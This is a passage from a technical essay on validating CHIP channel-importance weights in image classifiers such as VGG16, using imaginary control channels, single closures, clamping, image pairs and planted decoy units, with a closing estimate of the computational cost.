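CHIP allows a more direct control because the experimenter samples the gates. For each channel, they can add an imaginary channel to the regression. It has the same activation as the real one, but its gate comes from another mask with the same number of open channels. This gate doesn't control anything in the network, so the imaginary channel's true effect is zero.

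In the earlier example with stripes and grass, the unused grass channel got a weight of 0.14 with half the channels closed. With an imaginary copy of each channel and independent gates, least squares gives these weights:

| Channel | Real | Imaginary copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Grass | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The stripe channel clearly beats its copy, but the grass channel doesn't. This check needs only another regression on the existing perturbed dataset, with no new runs of the network. It exposes weights that come from correlations between photographs, but it can't detect damage from unnatural states, because closing an imaginary channel does no damage.

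### New masks and single closures

A fit can only be trusted near the intact network if someone tests it there. Shah and colleagues fitted COAR with one fraction of components ablated and tested it with others, and it still predicted the outputs better than all four competing methods. A similar test for CHIP would fit the weights as usual, then measure the errors separately with 50%, 20%, 5%, 1% and 0% of the layer's channels masked.

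Measuring the correlation separately at each masking rate matters because CHIP's masks vary so much in size. In the simplified layer, a class has a probability of 0.9 when at most 10% of the equally active channels are closed, and 0 otherwise. A surrogate that only counts open channels would correlate with the masked outputs at about 0.52, even though it treats all channels alike. At a fixed masking rate, its correlation would be zero.

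The new masks should also be random. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* warns that a search for alterations with a large effect usually finds pathological ones that trigger adversarial behaviour.

If a fit fails on light masks, the channels' effects don't simply add up, but the failure doesn't show why. Ordinary redundancy can cause this failure. For two redundant channels with activations of 2, a fit to half-closed masks predicts an intact score of 2.5 when the true score is 2. A pathway that no photograph uses can also cause it. In the two-channel network with the normally silent term, the same kind of fit predicts only a quarter of the intact score.

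Closing channels one at a time helps separate reliance from artefact. The experimenter compares the drop from each closure with the surrogate's estimate, which is the weight times the pooled activation. If a channel has a large estimated contribution but closing it does nothing, the experimenter can look for a substitute by closing it together with other highly ranked channels. Twenty channels form 190 pairs, which is manageable, while all 512 form 130,816. A large drop for some pair suggests redundancy, though closing two channels can also activate a previously inactive unit. If no pair produces a drop, the weight probably comes from the fit or from heavy masking.

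Agreement between the weights and single closures is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems, because both methods set channels to zero. If the zero value itself causes the damage, the two methods will agree even if the network does not rely on the information in those channels.

### Other fill-in values, normalization and clamping

The fourth check therefore repeats the single closures, setting the closed channel once to its mean and once to the best constant. The comparisons on language models showed that this choice can change both the size of the effects and their ranking. If a large drop vanishes with the best constant, that is evidence against the claim that the channel helps to distinguish zebras from horses, because a constant carries no information about the image.

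In networks with batch normalization, such as the Inception-V3 that Cui and colleagues also studied, part of the damage from masking may occur because the stored averages no longer match the network's activations. The experimenter can recalculate the averages on masked runs, once for each masking rate, so that all masks at that rate share them. Channels that keep their rank after this are safer candidates for channels the network relies on. Recalibration changes the network, so the resulting weights can be compared with the original ones but shouldn't replace them.

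The fifth check repeats the masked runs with every later unit clamped to its natural range, as in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. If closing a channel lowers the zebra logit by 4 without the clamps and by 3 with them, 75% of the effect remains.

The ranges there come from natural prompts with the same answer as the altered run. This is hard to apply to CHIP because many masked runs may give no clear answer. Ranges taken from photographs of every class avoid the problem but are wider, so they let more unusual activity through. The clamps also need to be tested on unmasked photographs, where they should change almost nothing.

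### Image pairs

The sixth check alters the image, whereas the first five alter the network's internals. After an editor paints out a zebra's stripes, the experimenter confirms that the stripe channel's activation falls and measures the change in the zebra logit. This alone doesn't show that the stripe channel caused the change in the logit, because the edit will also affect many other channels.

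In a second run, the network processes the edited photograph, but the experimenter restores the stripe channel to its activation on the original. Suppose the edit lowers the logit from 12 to 7 and restoring the channel raises it to 9. The channel then accounts for 2 of the 5 points in this comparison. If restoring a channel with a large weight leaves the logit unchanged in this pair and many others, the weight looks like an artefact.

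Restoring one channel combines activations from two images, so it may again put the network in an unnatural state, though the change is usually much smaller than closing half a layer's channels. Editing an image can also leave visible traces that the network responds to. Two real photographs of the same animal avoid these traces but differ in more ways. Nobody seems to have compared CHIP's weights with results from either edited pairs or pairs of real photographs.

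### A planted decoy

All six checks are limited because nobody knows which channels VGG16 relies on. The strongest check creates a case where part of the answer is known. The experimenter adds a unit that fires under some masks but stays silent on every test image when nothing is masked. The network's unmasked outputs on those images therefore stay exactly the same, so any change in the learned importance can only come from masked states.

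The simplest case is the earlier two-channel network, in which a₁ and a₂ are equal on every natural image (both 1 or both 2). The experimenter starts without the silent term, so the score is just a₁ and zeroing a₂ does nothing, and then adds the term as a decoy:

score = a₁ − 3·ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

No natural score changes, but the average drop from zeroing a₂ rises from 0 to 4.5, while the drop for a₁ stays at 1.5.

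| Measure, averaged over images | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure below, before the decoy | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zeroing one channel | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Linear fit, 10% of channels closed | 1.05 | 4.05 |
| Linear fit, 50% of channels closed | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Zeroing one channel, decoy clamped to its natural range | 1.5 | 0 |

The linear fits here avoid CHIP's problem with correlated activations because they treat each image separately and use only the mask as input, but they still give wrong results. Lighter masking moves a₁ closer to its original value but a₂ further from it.

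The decoy can also test the other checks. Single closures wrongly make a₂ look important. Clamping removes this false importance, as does filling a₂ with the best constant. Restoring a₂ on an image whose activations have fallen from 2 to 1 correctly has no effect, but restoring a₁ triggers the decoy and lowers the score to −1. A researcher who finds the same pattern in a real network will know which checks to trust, at least for decoys of this kind.

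This adapts the planted pathways in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, which went into language models. Nobody appears to have reported such a test for CHIP. In VGG16, no two channels will always be equal, so the decoy needs a threshold. Suppose channel 1 never exceeds channel 2 by more than 0.8 on any photograph. The added unit can compute

ReLU(z₁ − z₂ − 0.9)

where z₁ and z₂ are the pooled activations, and subtract a multiple of the result from the zebra logit. If z₁ is 2 and a mask closes channel 2, the unit outputs 1.1. The published version sets its threshold in a similar way, at the highest value on any benchmark prompt plus between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations. A threshold chosen on one set of photographs should be checked on another, because a new image could exceed it.

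If CHIP's stored outputs are probabilities, this particular decoy requires no new masked runs. The perturbed dataset already contains the pooled gated activations and the masked network's probability g for the class. Subtracting t from the logit changes that probability to

g′ = g·e⁻ᵗ / (1 − g + g·e⁻ᵗ)

With g = 0.9 and t = 3, the new probability is about 0.31. The experimenter can therefore compute the altered dataset directly, refit the weights, and compare the two fits. Sampling noise largely cancels because both fits use the same images and masks.

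A decoy with a large enough multiplier will make almost any method that relies on zeroed channels fail, so a single failure is not very informative. In the language models, pushing a planted unit one natural standard deviation past its threshold moved the margin between the two answers by about 3. A better test of CHIP would vary the multiplier and report how fast the weights change, alongside the typical effect of VGG16's own units. This would show how vulnerable the method is, but not how many such pathways VGG16 already contains.

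### Whether the decoy creates a real dependence

A defender of the weights can object that the decoy creates a new dependence, because the altered network needs a₂ to keep the added unit silent. The earlier reply about the two-channel network still applies, because fixing a₂ at 2 would leave every natural score unchanged.

A different decoy makes the objection harder to sustain. Suppose ten channels are all at 1 on natural images, the score is a₁, and the experimenter adds

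−ReLU(6 − total activation of the ten channels)

The total is 10 when no channels are closed, and this unit fires only when more than four are closed, so closing any one of the nine unused channels still has no effect. Yet a linear fit with half the channels closed gives each unused channel a weight of about 0.75, and gives a₁ about 1.75 instead of 1. The defender would have to say that the network relies on nine channels, any four of which it can lose without changing the score. The fit has picked up a response to heavy masking in general. Closing channels one at a time would reveal this error, although it missed the one in the two-channel network.

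### Channels known to matter

A method could pass the decoy test by giving every channel a weight near zero, so the test also needs a planted channel that the network certainly uses. For example, an experimenter could add a channel that responds only to a small blue square, connect it to the aeroplane logit, and put the square on half the test images. The fit should give this channel a large weight for aeroplanes. This is an easy case because the channel's effect on the logit is additive by construction. Shah and colleagues' backdoor experiment is harder and more realistic, since the network learned on its own to use the square.

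Vu and colleagues also used training to plant known mechanisms. They first trained a network on a detailed task, such as recognising digits, and then trained it to classify the digits only as even or odd. The final network should still process a 2 and a 4 differently, although both are even. They report that the neurons NeuCEPT selected consistently revealed the groups from the first task, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. This test has a less precise known answer than one with a planted channel, because the answer concerns how the network groups images and not which channels it needs. The second round of training may also have changed the mechanism.

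More recent benchmarks with known answers mostly concern language models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* lists models compiled from programs and partly synthetic models with known circuits, and its own planted pathways cover about 1.4 million interventions. Its preliminary test, on a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes, is closer to CHIP's setting. In that test, a threshold on distance from natural activations that caught 90% of the harmful changes also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones. Clamping flagged no harmless changes, as its design guarantees.

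A benchmark with known answers can still give unstable scores. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, some detection scores changed by up to 0.21. A planted test of CHIP should therefore use many decoys in different channels and classes, and report the spread of the scores.

### The cost

Closing each of 512 channels one at a time on 1,000 images takes 512,000 forward passes (runs of the network on one image), compared with about 130 million for CHIP's dataset. Each image needs about five times as many passes as it would with CHIP's 100 masks, so the lower total comes entirely from using fewer images. A check with 1,000 images can cover one class well or a sample of classes with few images each.

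| Step, on 1,000 images | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Refits on 20 randomized networks, 100 masks per image | 2,000,000 |
| New masks at five masking rates, 100 per rate | 500,000 |
| Single closures with zero | 512,000 |
| Single closures with the mean | 512,000 |
| Single closures with zero and later units clamped | 512,000 |

The total is about 4 million passes, or 3% of what the original dataset needed. Using image pairs, finding the best constants and recording natural ranges would add to this. The imaginary channels and the simple decoy need little beyond new regressions. For VGG16's last convolutional layer, the work takes less computation than 4 million full passes, because the 13 convolutional layers have to run only once per image. Each mask repeats only the pooling step and the three fully connected layers.
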